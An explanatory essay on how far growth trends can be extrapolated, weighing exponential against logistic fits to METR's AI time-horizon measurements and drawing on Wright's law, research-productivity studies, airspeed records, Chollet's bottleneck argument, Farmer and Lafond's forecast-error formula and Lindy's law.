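If measurements have a 30% error, a logistic curve's departure from exponential growth stays within that error until the curve reaches about 30% of its ceiling. The inflection point is then only 1.2 early doubling times away. For a quantity that doubles every seven months early on, this gives less than nine months' warning.

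METR's case is similar, since a 95% interval of a factor of two either way corresponds to a typical error of about 35%. A 30% shortfall is a lenient standard of proof, because a single METR measurement would put the original exponential outside its 95% interval only if the shortfall were about half, which happens at the inflection point.

In practice the bend is harder to see than this, because an analyst has to estimate the original exponential from points that already bend slightly. This makes the fitted line a little too shallow, which hides part of the shortfall. Nine independent measurements around the same date would reduce a 30% error to 10% and reveal the bend with about three doublings to go. However, METR's measurements are not independent, because all the models attempt much the same tasks.

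By the same arithmetic, a straight line on a logarithmic chart can rule out only a nearby ceiling. If the latest value is less than 30% below the exponential, the ceiling must be more than about 3.3 times that value, but it could be five times or five million times.

### Rival curves and unseen data

A logistic curve approaches an exponential as its ceiling goes to infinity. The best logistic curve therefore fits the data used for fitting at least as closely as the best exponential does, provided both fits measure error in the same way. The same is true of a curve with an extra parameter that allows for steepening. Because an extra parameter can follow random errors in the data as well as the trend, a closer fit doesn't prove that a curve is better.

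METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. METR also calls a logistic curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing. However, a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would fit just as well as an exponential.

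METR also gives a better reason, which is that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. If the data fall 10% short of an exponential, give or take 10 percentage points, the ceiling could be anywhere from five times the current level to infinity.

A curve that follows random errors in the data does worse on an out-of-sample test. METR's March note has an example from a different part of its method, the curve that relates each AI model's success rate to the length of the task. The note compares a dozen versions of this curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A version with one slope for all models predicted best. METR's standard version, which gives each model its own slope, did less well, evidently because the added flexibility captured more noise than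 signal.

That comparison held out tasks, as did Nguyen and Fithian's cross-validation, so neither can show which curve over time is right. A test of a trend has to hold out the latest dates. The analyst fits each curve to the data up to a cut-off date, extends it, and measures how far the later points are from it, preferably in logarithms. Holding out points at random is too easy a test, because a missing point can be roughly estimated from those on either side. The most convincing test compares new data with a curve published before the data existed.

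### Ge, Bastani and Bastani's logistic curve

In a February 2026 paper, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data do not support exponential growth, even over short periods. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, the most recent of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean the horizon had already passed half its ceiling. METR's original study had put the inflection point of any logistic curve far in the future.

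Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the fits weigh errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge, Bastani and Bastani minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on METR's old task set, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. Suppose a curve gives 10.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 190 for the newer model, so it is wrong by a factor of two for GPT-4 but by only 10% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In squared minutes, the errors are 29 for GPT-4 and 289 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the newer model's error counts ten times as much. In squared logarithms, GPT-4's error counts about 55 times as much as the newer model's.

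A curve fitted to raw minutes depends mostly on the last few models. On the old task set, the horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 138 for GPT-5 in August and 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. That is a fairly steady gain of 10 to 12 minutes a month, and less than one doubling overall. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its inflection point, so one fitted closely to these models will tend to have its inflection point among them, almost regardless of what happened between 2019 and 2024. When METR first evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it put the horizon at 162 minutes and called the model an on-trend improvement over GPT-5.

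Ge, Bastani and Bastani also compared their curves with METR's exponential by squared error in the horizon, and they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. METR fitted its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so measuring errors in raw minutes puts it at a disadvantage. Their curves also have more parameters, and the comparison used the same data as the fits, which they consider unavoidable with so few AI models. They offer their curves as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a rigorous forecast or a definitive rebuttal.

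Their more interesting model treats an AI system's capability as the product of its base ability and its reasoning ability, which comes from training the system to work through problems step by step. Each ability follows its own logistic curve. The fitted inflection point for base ability is 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. For reasoning ability, it is 6 June 2026. On this account, gains in reasoning drove most of the recent progress and will soon slow as well.

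A theorem in the paper describes what happens when many such parts multiply together. Take k logistic curves with inflection points at equal intervals α:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Between inflection points j and j + 1, the first j factors are close to their ceiling of 1, while the other k − j are still growing almost exponentially. The theorem bounds the product between e^(−α(k − j + 1)(k − j)/2)/20 and e^(−α(k − j)(k − j − 1)/2) in this interval, and between 1/4 and 1 after the last inflection point. The exponents are quadratic in the number of factors still growing, so on a logarithmic scale the product rises roughly like the left half of an upside-down parabola and then levels off.

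The growth rate is roughly the number of factors that have not yet passed their inflection points. With three factors whose inflection points are 4 units apart, the continuous growth rate is about 3 at the start, 2 midway between the first two inflection points, 1 midway between the next two, and 0.1 shortly after the last. The product can grow enormously, but its percentage growth never rises, because each factor's percentage growth only falls.

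METR's horizon, however, has grown faster since 2024. A product of logistic curves can match this only if a new factor enters partway through, and in the two-part model that factor is reasoning ability. The forecast of a plateau therefore assumes that no comparable factor will follow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani acknowledge that their model builds in this assumption, and that predicting another breakthrough takes expertise in the field rather than curve fitting.

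### The models released afterwards

Later models almost immediately exceeded the ceiling implied by the single logistic curve. The leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of about 90 to 140 minutes on METR's old task set, so a curve that passed near them at its halfway point in June would have a ceiling of roughly 3 to 4½ hours. The values for the new task set below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied them from METR's data file in October 2026.

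| Model | Released | Horizon on the old task set (95% interval) | Horizon on the new task set (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21.1) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 has a measured horizon on the task set that Ge, Bastani and Bastani used, and its interval is wide enough to include horizons well below the ceiling. The other two models were measured on a newer task set, so their horizons need to be adjusted for the change. The largest increase METR reported from switching to the new tasks was 55%, for GPT-5. If the switch had raised Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by as much, its horizon on the old tasks would still have been about 7.7 hours.

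METR's March note gives other reasons for caution about this model. Without the publicly available tasks, the model's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, and reasonable alternatives to METR's success curve lower it by up to 35%. Any one of these adjustments still leaves the horizon well above the ceiling.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists this paper first among forecasts that predicted a trend would flatten too early. It points out that a trend need not flatten just when someone analyses it. That is a fair criticism of the single logistic curve, but it doesn't show whether the two-part model is wrong, because that model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levels off only after that. When Metavert copied METR's data file, it had no models added after May 2026, and METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

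The newer models did not fit METR's original exponential very well either. Extrapolating from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a doubling time of 196 days gives a time horizon of about 3.8 hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6, less than a third of the measured horizon. A doubling time of 89 days gives 5.3 hours, at the bottom of the measurement's confidence interval. These results are strong evidence against a flattening in mid-2025, but they don't show that the growth rate is constant.

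### Four curves for the same data

A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's data with Bayesian methods. METR first estimates each AI model's horizon and then draws a line through the horizons. The post uses item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian did in Model 2, but estimates the trend over time together with the abilities and difficulties.

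The post fits four curves to ability over time. If ability grows linearly, the horizon grows exponentially, as on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, with an estimated doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). If ability follows a quadratic curve, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. The table gives the average predicted date for reaching each of two horizons at 50% success, with 95% intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures group's forecasts of automated coding.

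| Growth of ability | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
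| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

All four shapes fit about equally well. Their scores differ by at most about 6 points in the post's leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model would predict each result from all the others. The data therefore support a forecast that the horizon reaches one month in November 2027 about as well as a forecast that it never does. Each interval in the table is calculated as if its curve were correct, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about which curve to use.

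Leave-one-out scores are also a weak test of a trend, because when one result is left out, the same AI model's results on other tasks still show how capable it is, whatever the shape of the curve over time. Fitting the four shapes to models released before some date and predicting the results of later models would be more informative, though with so few models it might also end in a tie.

The post narrows the choice of curve slightly. The fitted power law bends upwards, so among power laws the data do not favour slowing growth. The post also fitted a curve in which ability becomes infinite on a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from the author's starting assumption, which means the data contained almost no information about the date.

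In the comments, a METR researcher objected that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the linear curve and a power law that bends slightly upward would fit the whole period well. The post's author then added the older data, which brought the scores even closer, to within about 3 points. But the data had a visible bend before mid-2024, so no single smooth curve fit them well. The author still preferred to use only the newer data, arguing that models from before the bend are little help in predicting the future.

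The other disagreement was about horizons at 80% success. The post claimed that METR's figures were about ten times too long because METR considers a task of typical difficulty for its length, whereas a user faces a random task, which may be much harder. The METR researcher replied that METR's success curve already includes the easy and hard tasks of each length. METR's 80% horizon for the newest model in the data was 42 minutes, which is between the post's estimates of about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 for a random one. The post's author withdrew the claim that METR measures typical tasks, but doubted that METR's method captures random ones either.

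Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post's figure was so low because many tasks have only an estimated human time. The post's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes a random task look riskier than it is. The problem is worst for long tasks, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The dispute moves the whole curve up or down but doesn't change the growth rate, and according to the post, it changes the forecast dates by no more than about a year.

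The post treats all human times as exact, and its author warns that the intervals are too narrow as a result. Korenblit, a data science student, later added measurement error to the model and tried a line with two slopes, estimating from the data where it bends. The bend fell in early 2024, after which ability rose more than seven times as fast. Korenblit calls the result "a lean, not a clear win" for the two-slope line, which received 64% of the weight when the two models were combined to predict as well as possible.

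## Finding what drives the trend

When several curves fit the same data equally well, as they do for METR's time horizons, finding out what produces the growth often helps more than fitting another curve. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of an epidemic, which forecasters can predict if they know how fast the disease spreads, how often patients recover and how many people are still susceptible. No such standard model exists for technology, but when a technology improves at a constant percentage rate, the usual candidate causes are growing production, growing research effort and a succession of new technologies.

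### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of what it cost to build aeroplanes. The rule now called Wright's law holds that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the number of units ever made, doubles. If x is cumulative output and c is the cost of a unit, then

c = Bx^(−w)

where B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a w of 0.32 means a 20% fall per doubling. The usual explanation is that firms learn by doing. Wright himself considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). Later writers applied his rule to whole industries whose designs keep changing.

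Time does not appear in Wright's law. It produces a steady yearly fall in cost only if cumulative output grows exponentially. Suppose x = Ae^(gt), where g is the continuous growth rate. Then

c = B(Ae^(gt))^(−w) = BA^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

If cost follows Wright's law with exponent w and cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate g, cost falls exponentially at the rate wg, which is Moore's law in its general form. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out the connection in 1979 by deriving Wright's law from the two exponential trends. If cost falls exponentially at a rate m while cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate g, eliminating time from the two equations gives Wright's law with w = m/g.

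The price of solar panels, for example, tends to fall by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative shipments, according to *I, Exponential* in Not Boring, an investor's newsletter. If cumulative shipments double every three years, the price falls by about 7% a year and halves roughly every nine years. If annual shipments then stay constant, cumulative shipments keep rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The next 20% fall in price takes 4.3 years, the one after that 8.7 and the third 17.3. The price no longer falls exponentially, even though manufacturers still learn as much from each doubling as before.

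### Wright against Moore on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues compared the two laws using records covering 10 to 39 years for technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and other industries. For each year in a record, they fitted the laws to only the earlier data and forecast the inflation-adjusted unit cost in later years. They measured the forecast errors on a logarithmic scale.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. A rule based on annual output alone, which represents economies of scale, did worse over short periods. This suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as scale. A rule that combined Wright's law with Moore's fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. The differences between the remaining rules were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies,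 so the technology being forecast matters more than the choice of rule.

The two laws nearly tie because cumulative output grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the data, and under that condition they give the same curve. Nagy and colleagues found that each technology's fitted w nearly matched Sahal's m/g. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law overestimated a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

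Even this slight advantage would be hard to use in practice. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative output, and the tests used manufacturers' actual later output, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. The two laws disagree only when the growth rate of output changes. If solar production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict that prices would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict the same rate of decline as before. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which law is right.

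Nagy and colleagues quote Bill Gates, who said of exponential improvement "that is rare" and blamed the computer industry for spoiling people's expectations. They disagree with him. In their data, beer and offshore gas pipelines also improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, only more slowly than computers. However, some of the exponential fits were rather poor, and the data include only products with at least ten years of unbroken price and output figures, which leaves out products that failed early. If the result holds even approximately, slow exponential trends are quite ordinary.

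It is also unclear how much of the fall in cost comes from increased production. Lower prices attract buyers, so falling costs can also increase production. Solar cells had both effects. According to Not Boring, satellites still made up 94% of the market in 1974 because their builders would pay about $100 a watt for a lightweight power source. But by 1973, a company backed by Exxon was selling cells for use on the ground at $20 a watt. It used waste silicon from the computer industry and accepted cells that were less efficient and less reliable.

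If the price falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a fivefold fall should take just over seven doublings, so the total number of cells ever made would have to grow nearly 150-fold. The company achieved that fall mostly by redesigning the product for a different customer. Wright's law may average over many such drops in price, but factory practice alone does not explain them.

### More researchers for the same growth

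Production cannot be the whole story for chips either, because manufacturers spend heavily on research to make each generation denser. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers would sustain a constant growth rate, and adding researchers would raise it. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort has risen substantially while productivity has fallen sharply. Doubling the density of chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

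Agriculture shows a similar pattern. According to a Slate Star Codex post summarising the study, crop research effort rose between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept growing by about 1% a year. Corn yields grew by around 3% a year, apparently with some decline in the rate. Relihan quotes the researchers' estimate that, for the American economy as a whole, research effort must double every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Clancy reviews the study alongside evidence from other papers and reaches the conclusion in his title, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*.

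The chip figures give a rough estimate of how much the trend depended on extra researchers. Chip density doubled about twenty times, so if the 18-fold increase in researchers was spread evenly, each doubling took about 16% more researchers than the one before. With its original number of researchers, the industry would have needed about 42 years instead of 20 for the first ten doublings, and more than 200 years for all twenty. This assumes that half as many researchers need exactly twice as long, which is probably too simple. Even so, it shows that a straight line on a logarithmic chart can depend on something the chart leaves out, such as a growing workforce.

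Some people question how Bloom and colleagues measure productivity. At a conference on the study, several people asked Michael Webb, one of its authors, whether it was fair to compare a percentage increase in transistors with an absolute number of researchers. They argued that productivity would look constant if both were totals or both were percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly questions why this comparison should be the benchmark.

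Webb replied that a discovery usually improves a chip by a percentage. If a new material makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension, about 5% more of them fit on the chip, whether it previously held a hundred or a million.

Whether research productivity rose or fell depends on how it is measured. Twenty doublings multiplied density by about a million, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Transistors added per researcher therefore rose about 58,000-fold, while percentage growth per researcher fell 18-fold. Density and the number of researchers both grew exponentially, but at such different rates that comparing totals with totals doesn't make productivity constant, contrary to what the questioners supposed. Webb's measure, percentage growth per researcher, is more useful for forecasting because the question is whether the percentage rate will continue. However productivity is defined,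 the industry kept adding researchers for as long as the trend lasted.

Whether it needed them all is less clear. One explanation offered at the conference was that a few excellent people make nearly all the progress and would have been in the field anyway. If so, the extra researchers contributed little, and the estimate of 200 years is far too long. The Slate Star Codex post questions this explanation, because a larger population should also contain more excellent people. It suggests instead that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. An alchemist found phosphorus in urine in the seventeenth century, whereas element 117 required a rare isotope from Tennessee, two Russian facilities and an international team of theorists.

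He goes further and argues that we should expect exponentially growing effort to produce steady progress. The number of local marathons in the world has grown from two in 1900 to more than 800 now, but marathon records have improved at a steady or slowing pace. If economic growth had risen as fast as the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50% a year. These comparisons make Bloom and colleagues' finding less surprising but more important for forecasts, because if steady growth normally needs exponentially growing effort, it should slow when the effort stops growing.

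Someone at the conference made this point, noting that there can't be more researchers than people. The post's author answered that predictions of this sort have a bad record, and that AI may eventually do research itself. His second answer is stronger because AI could add to the supply of research effort, which a good record of past growth doesn't do.

### One technology after another

A trend can also outlast the limits of the technology it began with. One kind of engine or chip often improves along a logistic curve, as engineers make the large improvements first and then approach a physical limit. If a new kind takes over whenever the old one nears its limit, the combined trend can remain close to exponential. Suppose each generation can reach ten times the performance of the last, and a new one takes over every ten years. Average growth is then 26% a year. If the interval lengthens to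 twenty years, growth falls to 12%, and if no new generation arrives, growth stops once the current one reaches its limit. The product of logistic curves in Ge, Bastani and Bastani's theorem also slows because no new curves are added.

DNA sequencing has gone through several generations of machine, but the airspeed record shows more clearly what happens when new generations stop arriving. It went through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record 19 years ahead of the earlier trend. It then rose by an average of 129 mph a year until 1965.

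In 1965 the air speed record was 2,070 mph. Anyone who extended the recent trend would have expected about 3,500 mph by 1976 and nearly 10,000 mph by now. In July 1976 an SR-71 Blackbird, an American reconnaissance aircraft, reached 2,193 mph, only 6% faster than the 1965 record, and no aircraft has broken its record in the fifty years since.

The author of *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* understands the reason to be that the existing engines had reached their limit and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop better ones. An engineer could have estimated the limit of the engines in advance. Predicting that no government or company would pay for the next generation called for a judgement about budgets and customers. (AI Impacts measures the record in miles per hour gained each year, and two straight lines describe it fairly well, so it is an example of successive technologies rather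 than of exponential growth.)

The growth of nuclear power in the United States was closer to a true exponential, although it was growth in adoption rather than performance. Output grew 75-fold between 1965 and 1978, or about 40% a year. After another eight years at that rate, annual output would have exceeded the whole country's electricity use in 2022. Instead, growth stopped, which Not Boring attributes to a mixture of economic, regulatory and cultural reasons. In nuclear fusion, the standard measure of performance, which multiplies density, temperature and confinement time, doubled every 1.8 years until the early 2000s. Progress slowed after governments concentrated their money on ITER, a very large and slow international project.

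Progress can resume after a plateau, though, as it did in other records that AI Impacts has compiled. The land speed record made little or no progress for 12 years from 1909, for 24 years from 1939 and for 27 years from 1970. The altitude record for crewed flight stopped rising for 16 years from 1935, resumed, and then stopped again in 1970. A forecaster who saw only the flat part of either series could easily have mistaken a gap between technologies for a permanent limit.

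### Chollet's argument from bottlenecks

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that science as a whole uses exponentially growing resources but progresses only linearly. In his view, people who call scientific progress exponential are usually counting papers or patents, which mainly reflect how many people work in science. He estimated that computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while knowledge had become only a few times broader.

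In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet cites a study by Michael Nielsen that asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries. The total significance of the discoveries in each period stayed roughly flat over the past century or more in physics, biology and medicine. Chollet argues that this happens because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. As a field grows, its researchers spend more time communicating with each other, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment.

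If a project consists of ten months of calculation and ten months of laboratory work, a computer a million times faster only halves its length. Shortening the project further requires speeding up the laboratory work.

Chollet also built a small simulation of a scientific field. It contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both between 0 and 100. Researchers take turns, and each spends 100 points of effort on the remaining discoveries that give the highest total impact. On average, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that progress becomes exponentially harder, and that exponentially growing resources therefore produce linear progress.

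His numbers do not support this. In an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact, so the third would achieve about 120 rather than 246. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 are much closer to a square-root rule, which predicts 801, 1,133 and 1,387. This is because, if researchers take the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort first, the random costs and impacts make the total grow with the square root of cumulative effort until about two-thirds of the field's impact is used up.

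Under a square-root rule, exponentially growing effort produces exponentially growing progress at half the rate. A field in Chollet's simulation would therefore grow exponentially for a while and then level off, much like a logistic curve. He allows that new fields can open up, but assumes that the impact of these openings declines in the same way.

Chips are a good test of the general claim because both research effort and results can be measured. Research effort rose 18-fold while density rose about a millionfold at a constant percentage rate, which is exponential progress, not linear. But the number of doublings grew linearly, by about five per decade, and each doubling took more research than the last. Chollet's "linear progress" and the constant percentage growth in Bloom and colleagues' data may well be the same pattern in different units.

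Experts' ratings of significance may behave more like a count of doublings than a count of transistors. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that people value each further gain in computer performance less than the last, so exponential improvement in performance can feel like linear improvement in usefulness. The commenter still considers bottlenecks the one valid part of Chollet's case, and the history of chips also supports the point about bottlenecks. After clock speeds stalled, a program that could use only one processor core gained much less from the extra transistors.

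Chollet mainly argues against the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI able to improve itself would improve faster and faster. In his model of such an AI, each discovery speeds up the search for the next but is smaller than the last by a fixed factor. The sum of its discoveries therefore approaches a ceiling, which also limits the AI's speed. Progress falls towards zero unless the AI receives exponentially more computing power. This result follows from assuming that discoveries shrink by a fixed factor, and his simulation of human research does not support that assumption.

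Chollet also concedes that such an AI could progress exponentially at first if enough large discoveries were available, and he calls the whole argument intuition rather than proof. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello replies to a later version of the argument, in which Chollet expects "linear or sigmoidal improvement" from self-improving systems. Crivello argues that civilisation has already grown exponentially and that an intelligence explosion remains possible.

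### A checklist for the cause of a trend

1. Which input is growing? It may be cumulative output, the number of researchers, spending or several of these. Plot it beside the trend on a logarithmic scale. Periods when the input grew unusually fast or slowly are the most informative, because they show whether the trend changed as well.
2. Who pays for it, and what do they get in return? Satellite builders paid for expensive solar cells because they needed them at once. A trend that depends on a few governments, as the airspeed record and fusion did, can end with a single budget decision.
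3. What is the input's ceiling, and how many doublings remain before it? If 1% of a country's workers are researchers and their number must double every 13 years, every worker will be a researcher in 86 years, assuming the workforce stays the same size. The same calculation applies to the money and electricity that AI companies use, where doubling times are much shorter.
4. Is a successor technology in sight? A working prototype with a higher physical limit is much better evidence than the fact that successors have always appeared before. It also needs someone willing to pay for its development while it is still worse than the technology it would replace.

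## Deciding how far ahead a trend can be extended

Even a forecaster who knows what drives a trend can rarely predict when it will stop. Critics of extrapolation often point out, correctly, that every exponential ends, but that doesn't help to date the end. For example, a quantity that doubles every seven months has about two years of growth left if it can grow tenfold, just under six years if it can grow a thousandfold, and nearly twelve if it can grow a millionfold.

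A distant ceiling is a weak reason to extend a fast exponential trend far into the future. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold adds only about ten doublings, which a fast trend soon completes.

The LessWrong post *all exponentials are eventually s curves* argues that an exponential curve is only half a model, and that an S-shaped curve would at least have the right shape. Several commenters disagree. They point out that someone calculating where a baseball will land treats gravity as constant, even though it weakens with height, because the error is negligible over that distance. They also note that an S-curve that puts today at the halfway point is badly wrong if today is really at 1% of the ceiling. One commenter suggests ending the horizontal axis at the last date the forecaster is willing to defend. That seems the best answer, provided there is some way to choose the date.

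### How forecast errors grow

Past forecasts are one guide. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly extrapolations of technology costs should go wrong, and then checked the answer against 53 technologies. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by a constant plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

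Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n is a shock with standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms instead assumes that the cost soon returns to the line after an unusual year. In a random walk the shock is permanent, and the next year starts from wherever the cost ended up. The forecast therefore starts from the latest cost and extends the average change over the last m years.

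A forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive in each of the τ years, and since each has variance K², together they contribute τK². The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m past changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. Extending it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

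variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table uses this formula with K = 0.15, the value for solar modules. An entry of 1.72 means a typical error (one standard deviation) is a factor of 1.72 in either direction.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 15 past changes | 33 past changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 1.84 | 1.72 |
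| 20 | 4.48 | 2.79 | 2.34 |

A longer record hardly improves a forecast of next year's cost, but it nearly halves the typical error twenty years ahead. The two parts of the variance are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the record, m. Beyond that point, most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the true rate, which is a good reason to be wary of any forecast with a horizon longer than its data record.

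To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead, starting from each past year and using only the five most recent changes at that point. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because an unusually good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. When they added a parameter, θ, for this correlation, a value of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every horizon. Forecasting from longer records reduced the errors about as much as expected.

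Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in the price of solar modules up to 2013, when a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. The drift was −0.10, so the central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The simple formula gives a variance of 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.76. For the price not to fall, its logarithm would have to end up at least 1.7, or 2.2 standard deviations, above the forecast, which has a probability of about 1.3%. Allowing for the correlation raises the standard deviation to 1.03 and the probability to 5%, the figure that Farmer and Lafond report. The 95% range for the 2030 price is then $0.02 to $1.13.

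By the same method, the chance that modules would cost more after one year was about 26%. So as the horizon lengthens, the price forecast becomes less precise, but the probability that the price will be lower increases.

Faster trends are usually less predictable, because K tends to rise with the rate of improvement. DNA sequencing had the fastest decline of the 53, with a drift of −0.84 and a K of 0.83, measured from only 13 yearly prices. The central forecast is that its price will fall 4,400-fold in ten years. Even without the correlation, the 95% range for that fall runs from about 4-fold to nearly 5 million-fold. With a trend like this, we can confidently forecast that prices will fall but can say little about how far.

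The test somewhat favored extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster partway through the record would not have known which ones to drop. The longest-range forecasts also tended to overestimate progress slightly, although few records were long enough to test this. The test covers only costs, so it doesn't show whether benchmark scores or time horizons behave the same way.

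### Lindy's law

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues against predicting an early end to AI's progress. He begins with forecasters who expected trends to flatten too soon. United Nations projections kept showing birth rates levelling off in countries where they went on falling, and official energy forecasts made much the same mistake about the growth of solar power. His third example is the logistic curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted to METR's time horizons. These cases show that forecasters make this mistake but not how often, because he picked forecasts that had failed. He also discusses the airspeed record, and anyone who predicted in 1965 that its rise would continue would have been wrong.

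Alexander advises understanding the process behind the trend. Where nobody does, he proposes Lindy's law as the default, by which a process will continue, on average, for about as long as it already has. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces the name to an anecdote about comedians' careers and a delicatessen called Lindy's. In the version Alexander uses for his calculation, something that has lasted t₀ years has a probability of t₀/t of reaching a total age of t, so it has a one-half chance of lasting another t₀ years.

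Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old when he wrote. Its chance of reaching nine years was 7/9, so the chance that it would end within two years was 2/9, or 22%.

His wording and his figure come from different versions of the law. The 22% follows if the *median* remaining life equals the present age. If the *mean* remaining life equals the present age, which is what "on average" usually means, the chance of reaching nine years is (7/9)², so the chance of ending within two years is 40%. Ord shows that the two versions can't both be true of the same thing. Under the median version, the mean remaining life is infinite, because a few things last for an enormously long time.

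Alexander defends the law with an example of two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers would expect the second to erupt much sooner, because it would be a remarkable coincidence to arrive at the first within an hour of its next eruption after such a long wait.

Ord has a less mysterious justification. Suppose a trend has the same unknown chance of ending each year. Each year it survives is evidence that this chance is small, so its expected remaining life grows even though the chance itself hasn't changed. If every yearly chance from 0 to 100% was equally likely at the start, a trend that has survived seven years has a 20% chance of ending in the next two, close to Alexander's 22%.

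The strongest objection to Lindy's law comes from Caves (2008). *Predicting future duration from present age* examines a rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott that is the same as the median version of the law. Gott reasons that an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a thing's life. Caves accepts this for an observer who doesn't yet know the thing's age, but argues that once the age is known, the forecast depends on what the observer already believed about how long such things last. He concludes that the rule is suitable only when there are no identifiable time scales.

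For predicting when the Chicago White Sox would next win the World Series, the number of teams in the league was more informative than the length of their wait. In 1996 they had not won since 1917, and Gott's rule, which uses only the length of the wait, gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming they had the same chance each year as about thirty other teams gives 26%. They won in 2005, though one result can't settle which figure was better.

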